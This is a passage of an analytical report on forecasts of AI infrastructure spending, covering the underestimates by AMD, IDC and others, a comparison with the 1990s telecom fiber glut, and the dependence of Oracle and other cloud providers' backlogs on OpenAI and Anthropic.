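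CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025) notes that the $1 trillion estimate was twice the previous one, but it covered a larger market. China Daily (2025) reports that it included ordinary processors and networking chips. AMD's July 2026 estimates for accelerators and server processors total $1.62 trillion without networking chips. On a comparable basis, the forecast therefore rose by more than 60% in eight months, rather than 40%.

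AMD's 2030 forecast for the server processor market has risen even faster. *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (Burke, 2026) puts the mid-2025 forecast at roughly $60 billion. *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030* (Wang, 2026) reports that the forecast then went from more than $120 billion to about $220 billion in three months of 2026. AMD made this last increase because it changed its view of how much ordinary processing AI agents will need as they use tools and coordinate their work, since three months of sales can't justify nearly doubling a 2030 forecast.

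Burke considers the new accelerator estimate better founded than most keynote figures because AMD drew on its work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those customers know their own plans, but not whether they will have the revenue to carry them out. The research firm TBR calls the estimate "a best-case scenario" in *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*.

### 451 Research, MarketsandMarkets and Intersect360

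In October 2025, with only three months of the year left, 451 Research forecast AI infrastructure revenue of more than $250 billion for 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). It later counted $337 billion, up to 35% more. The firm had meanwhile widened its definition to include more kinds of rented accelerators. But all rented accelerators together brought in only $20 billion that year, so the change explains less than a quarter of the $87 billion gap.

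In May 2026, 451 Research raised its forecast of total revenue through 2030 by 25%, from about $3.8 trillion to $4.8 trillion. S&P Global attributes the increase to vendors' strong results, more fundraising and acquisitions by cloud providers and AI developers than expected, and the announcement of many projects of hundreds of megawatts or more. If the old forecast started near $250 billion, the higher starting point accounts for the whole increase, and 451 Research now expects slower percentage growth after 2025 than it did before.

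MarketsandMarkets' *AI Infrastructure Market* forecasts growth of 19.4% a year, from $135.8 billion in 2024 to $394.5 billion in 2030. The forecast probably dates from late 2024. IDC's total for 2025 was already 81% of the amount forecast for 2030, and 451 Research's was 85%. IDC expects the market to exceed that forecast in 2026.

MarketsandMarkets counts processors, memory, networks, storage and server software, while IDC counts complete servers and storage. This difference in scope probably matters less than the growth rate, because IDC's total for 2024, $153 billion, was only 13% higher than MarketsandMarkets'. But MarketsandMarkets attributes only 36% of 2024 revenue to North America, while IDC attributed 59% of spending in the first half of that year to the United States alone. MarketsandMarkets may therefore have missed some of the hyperscalers' purchases, which grew fastest afterwards.

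At least one recent forecast is low. Intersect360 Research's *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 spending at more than $300 billion, about the same as IDC, but forecasts only a little over $520 billion in 2030, which is growth of about 12% a year. If IDC is right about 2026, spending would have to stay almost flat for the next four years to match that forecast.

### Forecasts of hyperscalers' spending

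Stock analysts, who talk to the hyperscalers every quarter, have also underestimated their capital expenditure. Goldman Sachs pointed out in December 2025 that the consensus forecast at the start of both 2024 and 2025 was for growth of about 20%. Actual growth exceeded 50% in both years.

In December 2025, analysts' consensus forecast for hyperscalers' spending in 2026 was $527 billion. It has since risen 47%, to $777 billion, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same companies. The analysts were underestimating budgets that the companies themselves would set within the next twelve months.

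### Internet traffic in the 1990s

The best-known forecasting error in the opposite direction came from the telecommunications industry. In the late 1990s, executives, investors and US officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Much of the support came from WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when large numbers of people first went online.

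Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then at AT&T Labs, collected data from network operators and found that internet traffic was only about doubling each year. Odlyzko later estimated that traffic on the main US networks grew a little more than 30-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2002. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 300,000-fold.

Telecommunications companies laid fiber for the faster rate. New equipment also let each fiber carry many more signals at once, so the companies needed fewer fibers for the same traffic. By 2002, less than 3% of the installed US fiber was in use, according to an estimate that The Wall Street Journal reported. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt that January with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singapore company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million the following year. WorldCom also went bankrupt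 in 2002, though accounting fraud contributed to its collapse.

AI use is now growing at almost exactly the rate that telecommunications companies claimed for the internet in the late 1990s. AMD reports that the number of tokens consumed each month rose 158-fold in two years, doubling every 100 days. This figure has better support than the internet claim had at the time, because Epoch AI also finds growth of about tenfold a year. But internet traffic did grow that fast for two years, and the mistake was to assume that the growth would continue at that rate.

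### How investors can lose money while demand grows

Traffic doubled every year through the telecommunications crash. Investors lost money because capacity grew faster than traffic and competition pushed prices down. If a network carries twice as much traffic at half the price, its revenue doesn't grow and its debts remain the same.

The same can happen with AI data centers. Suppose that owners expand capacity by 45% a year for five years, while use grows 28% a year. Use would more than triple, but capacity would grow 6.4-fold, leaving 54% of it in use. A gigawatt of capacity that needs $10.5 billion a year to cover its costs and earn a 10% return would bring in about $5.6 billion. Depreciation and operating costs alone come to about $6.5 billion, so the owner would lose money even if prices held. Owners with idle chips would probably cut prices to attract customers.

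Much of the fiber in the earlier networks never carried any traffic, whereas customers currently reserve most new data center capacity before construction, and the rental price of older Nvidia chips rose in early 2026. But excess data center capacity would be harder to put to use later. Fiber lasts for decades, so later owners could wait for traffic to grow. Chips last perhaps five years, so an owner who waited that long for customers would have to buy new ones.

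### Errors from a single boom

Forecasters' recent underestimates are a reason to expect that spending in 2026 and 2027 could again exceed published forecasts, but they are much weaker evidence about 2030. IDC, AMD, 451 Research and the stock analysts all underestimated the same surge in spending by the same few companies, so their errors are closer to one observation than to a dozen independent ones.

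The size of past errors is more informative than their direction. IDC's February 2025 forecast, extended to 2029, differs from its latest forecast for that year by a factor of 3.6. If its current forecast of $1.21 trillion for 2030 were wrong by the same factor, spending that year could be as high as $4.4 trillion or as low as $340 billion, barely more than in 2025.

Forecasters who follow vendors' guidance will also be late to notice a downturn, because guidance depends on orders and plans that customers can still change. In late 2000, Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, still expected its sales to grow by more than half that fiscal year. In the spring of 2001, its revenue fell 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

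Publication adds a further delay. IDC released its results for the first quarter of 2026 on July 21, so a fall in spending that began in January would have appeared in its data more than six months later.

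## Forecasts that depend on a few customers

Vendors base much of their guidance on signed contracts, and two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for a large part of those contracts' value. Analysts call this customer concentration, the share of a seller's revenue or backlog that comes from a few buyers.

### From a signed contract to a revenue forecast

A company that signs a contract to rent out computing for several years can't count the money as revenue until it delivers the computing. Until then, the amount belongs to its backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations. The backlog changes each quarter as follows:

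closing backlog = opening backlog + new contracts − revenue earned from contracts − cancellations and reductions

Oracle, a database company that has become one of the largest sellers of AI computing, had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May 2026 and $664 billion at the end of August. It earned $19.3 billion of revenue in those three months, according to Oracle (2026). If all of that revenue came out of the backlog and nobody canceled, new contracts and renewals must have added about $45 billion. Oracle attributes more than $30 billion to new AI contracts.

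A seller turns a backlog into a forecast by adding up the revenue it expects from each contract each year, then adding a guess about contracts it hasn't signed yet. The guess can be a small part of the forecast. When Oracle published a five-year forecast in September 2025, its chief executive at the time, Safra Catz, said that most of the revenue was already in the backlog (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Most of Oracle's $664 billion backlog will take years to become revenue. The company expects to earn only 13% of it, or about $86 billion, within a year, according to Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*. Oracle expects to earn about half within three years, according to 龙, in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's September earnings call. Revenue from the backlog would have to average about $123 billion a year in the second and third years.

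A signed contract can still produce less revenue than the seller forecast, or produce it later.

Oracle earns nothing from a data center that isn't running. In June 2026 it expected to deliver nearly 1 GW of capacity in the following quarter, according to investor notes by Dolphin Research, but it delivered 850 MW. Analysts have asked about possible delays at its sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin, and management says any delays there won't affect revenue in the current fiscal year. A delay normally postpones revenue, but some contracts let the customer drop capacity that arrives late.

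The customer may also run out of money. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion in November 2026. The contract gives Oracle a legal claim to the money, but OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows or investors keep funding it.

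Some contracts allow cancellation. Even where they don't, a customer in difficulty can ask for a lower price, and the data center's owner may agree. Running a gigawatt costs about $1.2 billion a year, while the owner needs about $10.5 billion to recover the investment and earn a return. As the customer knows, an owner with no other tenant loses less by accepting half the agreed price than by switching the machines off.

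### Oracle's October 2025 forecast

On October 16, 2025, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, presented a forecast for the company's cloud infrastructure business, which rents out computing. Magouyrk (2025), in *Financial Analyst Meeting*, gave these figures for fiscal years ending in May:

| Fiscal year | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $18 billion | 80% |
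| 2027 | $34 billion | 89% |
| 2028 | $77 billion | 126% |
| 2029 | $129 billion | 68% |
| 2030 | $166 billion | 29% |

From fiscal 2026 to 2030, this is growth of 74% a year. Oracle measures from the $10 billion of fiscal 2025 and gets 75%.

Five weeks earlier, the forecast for 2030 had been $144 billion. Oracle then signed $65 billion of new contracts within 30 days. Nellis and Varghese report in *Oracle expects cloud sales of $166 billion by 2030 as business expands* that these came from four customers, including Meta but not OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's $300 billion contract equaled 66% of the $455 billion backlog that Oracle had reported for the end of August. In *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*, Chalfin and Pugh (2025) name the OpenAI contract as a main driver of the forecast.

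Suppose that OpenAI's payments are equal, so $60 billion of the $166 billion in fiscal 2030 comes from OpenAI. The table shows what happens if it pays less, or if Oracle builds everything a year late:

| | Revenue in fiscal 2030 | Growth per year from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | $166 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI pays half | $136 billion | 66% |
| Oracle's whole plan runs a year late | $129 billion | 64% |
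| OpenAI pays nothing | $106 billion | 56% |

Revenue would still grow 56% a year even though Oracle would have lost 36% of its expected revenue in 2030, so growth rates are a weak measure of risk when the starting value is small. A one-year construction delay would reduce Oracle's 2030 revenue slightly more than OpenAI paying half would, so the forecast depends about as much on construction as on OpenAI's finances.

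Oracle's profit is more sensitive than its revenue to a customer paying less. Magouyrk gave the example of a six-year contract worth $60 billion, or $10 billion a year. Oracle would spend $570 million up front and then $6.4 billion a year, leaving a gross profit of $21 billion, or 35%. If the customer paid 36% less each year, the yearly profit would disappear, because most of the costs are for equipment and buildings that Oracle couldn't return. Oracle expects gross margins of 65% to 80% in its conventional cloud and software businesses, so it could lose a much larger share of that revenue and still make a gross profit.

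### Oracle's results since the forecast

Oracle's quarterly reports show both the backlog and cloud infrastructure revenue rising steadily:

| Quarter ending | Backlog | OpenAI's $300 billion as a share | Cloud infrastructure revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $455 billion | 66% | $3.3 billion |
| November 2025 | $523 billion | 57% | $4.1 billion |
| February 2026 | $553 billion | 54% | $4.9 billion |
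| May 2026 | $638 billion | 47% | $5.8 billion |
| August 2026 | $664 billion | 45% | $7.4 billion |

The OpenAI column assumes that OpenAI still accounts for $300 billion of Oracle's backlog. The true share is lower if Oracle has already earned some of that money, and higher if OpenAI has signed new contracts.

Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue for fiscal 2026 was about $18 billion, as forecast. Its guidance for the quarter that ended in November implies revenue of about $9 billion, and if revenue stayed at that level until May, the fiscal 2027 total would slightly exceed the forecast $34 billion. The forecast for fiscal 2028, which starts in June 2027, is harder to meet because it requires yearly revenue to more than double to $77 billion.

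At its investor day in October 2026, Oracle (2026) kept its target of at least $225 billion of total revenue in fiscal 2030, which implies growth of about 35% a year from fiscal 2026. Oracle (2025) had planned for cloud infrastructure to provide nearly three-quarters of that total. The company has since raised its guidance for total revenue in fiscal 2027 from $85 billion to at least $90 billion.

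Oracle's backlog has grown by $141 billion since November 2025, but its fiscal 2030 target of $166 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue hasn't changed. One likely reason is that Oracle can sell only as much computing as it can build. Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* that the company plans to have more than 10 GW of data center capacity by the end of fiscal 2028. If all of the targeted revenue came from AI computing at $10.5 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, Oracle would need 11 to 16 GW.

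Building that much has strained Oracle's finances. It spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in during fiscal 2026, and in July S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, the grade for risky debt. Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. Customers and suppliers will help finance this. Customers made $11.4 billion of long-term prepayments in the quarter to August. Some customers will bring their own chips, and equipment makers will let Oracle pay later.

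On November 21, Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needs to fulfill its OpenAI contract, and dismissed in advance any reports to the contrary as "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). webindia123's *Oracle says OpenAI contract fully funded* (2026) reports that Oracle has almost finished its campus in Abilene, Texas, and expects to start handing over racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips at another Texas site, Shackelford, within weeks.

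This makes a delivery failure less likely, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI can pay. Oracle expects to bring in $30 billion more cash than it spends in fiscal 2029. If it lost $60 billion of payments that year, after the data centers were built, it would run a cash deficit unless it found other tenants.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave

Other cloud providers depend on the same two customers. Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI* relays a report by The Information from May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion backlog at major cloud providers. Estimates from about the same time split it by company:

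| Company | Share of backlog | Customers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 54% | OpenAI |
| Amazon | 51% | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 49% | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Google | 43% | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Microsoft's share is the easiest to check, because the company told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog, which was then $625 billion according to the trade site Cloud Wars. Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of computing, which would be another 5% of the backlog. Oracle's 54% is the reported $300 billion divided by its February backlog, and that share has since fallen.

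Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* quotes a report by The Information that Anthropic committed $200 billion to Google over five years. If that is 43% of Google Cloud's backlog, the total was about $465 billion, almost twice the $240 billion that Cloud Wars listed a few months earlier. Anthropic's contract could therefore account for most of the increase.

CoreWeave's OpenAI contracts were worth up to $22.4 billion in September 2025, about 40% of its $55.6 billion backlog. CoreWeave has signed other large customers since, so this share is probably out of date.

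A customer with a long contract usually accounts for a larger share of backlog than of current revenue, because most businesses pay for cloud services as they use them or sign much shorter contracts. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* puts the two AI companies' expected spending on AWS in 2027 at about $40 billion. That is 22% of AWS's current run rate of $184 billion, and AWS expects to be much larger by then. Losing both customers would badly hurt Amazon's growth but leave most of its cloud business in place. Oracle and CoreWeave would have much less business left if they lost their largest customers.

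### A count of $1.57 trillion

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing that the newsletter tracks:

| Buyer | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | 47% |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion | 5% |
| Meta | $65.2 billion | 4% |
| Others | about $32 billion | 2% |

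The 89% share is calculated correctly but is probably too high for the whole market. AIStockWire lists about $300 billion of contracts for Oracle, all from OpenAI, but Oracle's total backlog is $664 billion. The missing $364 billion includes some ordinary software and support, as well as large AI contracts with other customers. AIStockWire's count is also too low for Anthropic, whose November 2026 filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments, including leases. If all of Oracle's missing backlog is AI computing for other customers, correcting both omissions gives OpenAI and Anthropic about $1.63 trillion of $2.16 trillion, or 75%.

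The totals also depend on what counts as a commitment. Published figures for Anthropic alone range from $475 billion to $895 billion:

| Anthropic's commitments | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases in the October 2026 filing |
| $517 billion | Agreements signed in the 11 months to September |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire's count, with some contracts at their maximum value |
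| Up to $750 billion | October filing, including leases of chips |
| $895.4 billion | November filing, purchases and leases |

Kahn reports both figures from the October filing. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) cites The Information for the $517 billion. Some contracts set a maximum that the customer may never reach, so counting them at face value overstates what the customer must pay.

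AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that set minimum payments. Anthropic can leave any of these three agreements if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem, and can end parts of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, because OpenAI isn't a public company. So only 28% of the $1.57 trillion is publicly known to be non-cancelable.

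OpenAI and Anthropic make up a smaller share of total spending on AI infrastructure than of signed contracts. OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on computing from 2026 through 2030, and Anthropic owes $447.5 billion before 2031, a total of about $1.3 trillion. A gigawatt of data center capacity that costs $40 billion and rents for $10.5 billion a year brings in $52.5 billion over five years. At that ratio, $1.3 trillion would pay for about $1 trillion of infrastructure, or one-seventh of the $7 trillion that Gartner expects AI providers to spend from 2026 through 2030. The actual share is higher, because data centers that open late in the decade will still bring in rent after 2030. But hyperscalers also build a great deal for their own products and for customers without long contracts.

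### How concentration increases uncertainty

A seller with many customers can expect some of its forecasting errors to cancel out. Let wᵢ be customer i's share of forecast revenue and σ the typical percentage error in forecasting what any one customer will pay. Customer i then contributes an error of wᵢσ to the total. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so the typical error of the total is

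σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With 100 equal customers, each share is 0.01 and the square root is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.10. If one customer holds 66% and 99 others divide the rest equally, it is 0.66, almost entirely because of the large customer. The right-hand column assumes, for illustration, that σ is 30%:

| Customers | Square root | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 equal customers | 0.10 | 3% |
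| One with 45%, 99 sharing the rest | 0.45 | 14% |
| AIStockWire's count | 0.63 | 19% |
| One with 66%, 99 sharing the rest | 0.66 | 20% |

By this measure, the contracts in AIStockWire's count are almost as concentrated as Oracle's backlog was in August 2025. Oracle's backlog has since become less concentrated.

The formula is too optimistic about sellers with many AI customers, whose fortunes aren't independent. If investors lost confidence in AI, many AI companies would struggle to raise money at once. When every pair of customers has a correlation of ρ, the square root becomes

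√(ρ + (1 − ρ) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²))

With a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises from 0.10 to 0.55 for 100 equal customers, and from 0.66 to 0.78 for the seller with a 66% customer. Having many customers still helps, but much less. Oracle therefore reduces its risk more by signing Meta, which can pay from its advertising income, than by signing another AI company that relies on the same investors as OpenAI.

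### Anthropic's own customers

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn reports that its backlog of customer commitments was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. This was slightly less than its revenue in the quarter that had just ended, and only 2% of the $475 billion or more it had agreed to spend on cloud computing. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage.

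Five customers provide about 25% of Anthropic's revenue. If those five are equal in size and all other customers are small, the square root in the formula above is about 0.11. Anthropic's revenue is therefore much less exposed to the loss of a single customer than Oracle's backlog is. The greater risk is that many customers could cut back at once. Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering discounts to businesses that sign multiyear contracts with minimum payments.

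Even a 20% cut in spending by Anthropic's customers would lower its estimated revenue run rate from $80 billion to $64 billion, less than the $69.8 billion it owes for computing within twelve months. Anthropic has enough cash to cover such a gap for a few years. But it would have little reason to sign more contracts, and its suppliers' forecasts assume that it will.

Cloud partners handled nearly half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing to Anthropic, also bring it many of its customers. This gives them an interest in Anthropic's success, but it makes Anthropic dependent on companies that sell competing models. If business customers switched to Google's Gemini, for instance, Google would lose some of Anthropic's business but gain revenue from its own models, so a fall in Anthropic's sales wouldn't hurt all of its suppliers equally.

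### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Many suppliers also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. When Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. AMD used its own shares instead of cash, giving OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million of them for almost nothing as OpenAI buys AMD's chips and meets other conditions.

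In a simplified example, a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the provider's computing. The computing costs the provider $6.5 billion to supply. The provider reports $10 billion of revenue and $3.5 billion of gross profit, and owns shares that it values at $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by $6.5 billion. This is a good investment if the AI company prospers, but if it fails, the shares become worthless and the revenue stops, leaving the provider $6.5 billion worse off than if it had done nothing.

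The revenue is real under accounting rules, but it is poor evidence of demand because no outside customer has paid anything. Jurrien Timmer, who directs global macroeconomic research at the investment manager Fidelity, warned that "the bubble might not be in valuations but in (circular) earnings" (quoted in Prior, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*).

However, suppliers' money pays for only part of the AI companies' computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn revenue from customers at a rate of about $130 billion a year, and both have raised large sums from investors that aren't their suppliers. Suppliers that bought Anthropic shares early have also made large gains, which would offset some lost sales.

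Oracle shifts some of its risk to customers that prepay or bring their own chips, and to equipment makers that let it pay later. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, and Oracle then paid its suppliers late, the loss would reach companies that have no contract with OpenAI.

### The share price falls of October 8, 2026

On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion, not the roughly $70 billion that investors had been using. The shares of companies that sell AI equipment and computing fell the same day. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, lists these declines from CNBC:

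| Company | Fall during the day |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8% |
| Oracle | 6% |
| Intel | 6% |
| Super Micro (server maker) | 6% |
| AMD | 5% |
| Broadcom | 5% |
| Nvidia | 3% |

The gap came from the difference between net and gross counting, and OpenAI hadn't lost any sales. Cape Fear Advisors also searched the seven companies' filings for October 8 and 9 and found no mention of OpenAI, so nothing suggests that their contracts had changed.

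It's hard to know how much of the fall the report caused, since other news also moves share prices. Shares in CoreWeave and Oracle, which have large OpenAI contracts, were among those that fell most, but Intel's fell as much as Oracle's. Investors may have sold AI hardware shares generally instead of working out which companies depended on OpenAI.

Good news can also spread between companies in the same supply chain, though their shares don't always move together. When Oracle published its new cash flow targets on October 28, its shares rose about 11%. Shares of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centers, rose roughly 16%, and CoreWeave's rose about 7%, but Nvidia's fell about 1%.

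### Why the risk may be smaller than it looks

Most of the two AI companies' contracts are take-or-pay, according to The AI Corner, so the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the computing. This protects suppliers if a customer that can pay needs less than it ordered, but protects them less if the customer can't pay. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would cover a little over two years of its Oracle contract, but it also has to pay Microsoft, Amazon and others.

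Suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle renewed or resold every GPU whose contract expired, at prices 20% above the original contracts. Most of these chips were at least four years old, and customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPUs. At present, Oracle could probably replace a customer of ordinary size easily.

In the quarter before that, contracts for 35,000 GPUs expired at Oracle. Existing customers renewed 92% of them, so Oracle had to find new customers for only about 2,800 GPUs. Replacing OpenAI would be a much larger task, because its $60 billion a year would pay for roughly 4 to 6 GW, or 1.1 million to 1.6 million accelerators.

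The effect would also depend on why OpenAI was struggling. If it had lost customers to Anthropic or Google, these rivals would need more computing and might take over its data centers. If companies were spending less on AI generally, every cloud provider would be looking for tenants at once, and rental prices would fall.

Oracle's customer base is becoming broader. If OpenAI's part of the backlog is still $300 billion, the rest has grown from $155 billion to $364 billion in a year. Dolphin Research notes that four customers each signed contracts worth more than $8 billion in spring 2026. Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* expressed "a fair degree of confidence" even in the September 2025 forecast, when OpenAI's share of the backlog was at its highest. Some investors were more doubtful. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle's shares had their largest fall in almost nine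 months after the company presented its long-range outlook that October, and named the speed of construction as the main question.

The research firm Bernstein considers contract risk limited in the near term. Current results support that view, since Oracle's data centers are full and its revenue is ahead of plan. OpenAI also has enough cash for now. But Oracle forecast that its annual cloud infrastructure revenue would grow by $148 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2030, and $132 billion of that increase has to come after the current fiscal year ends in May 2027.
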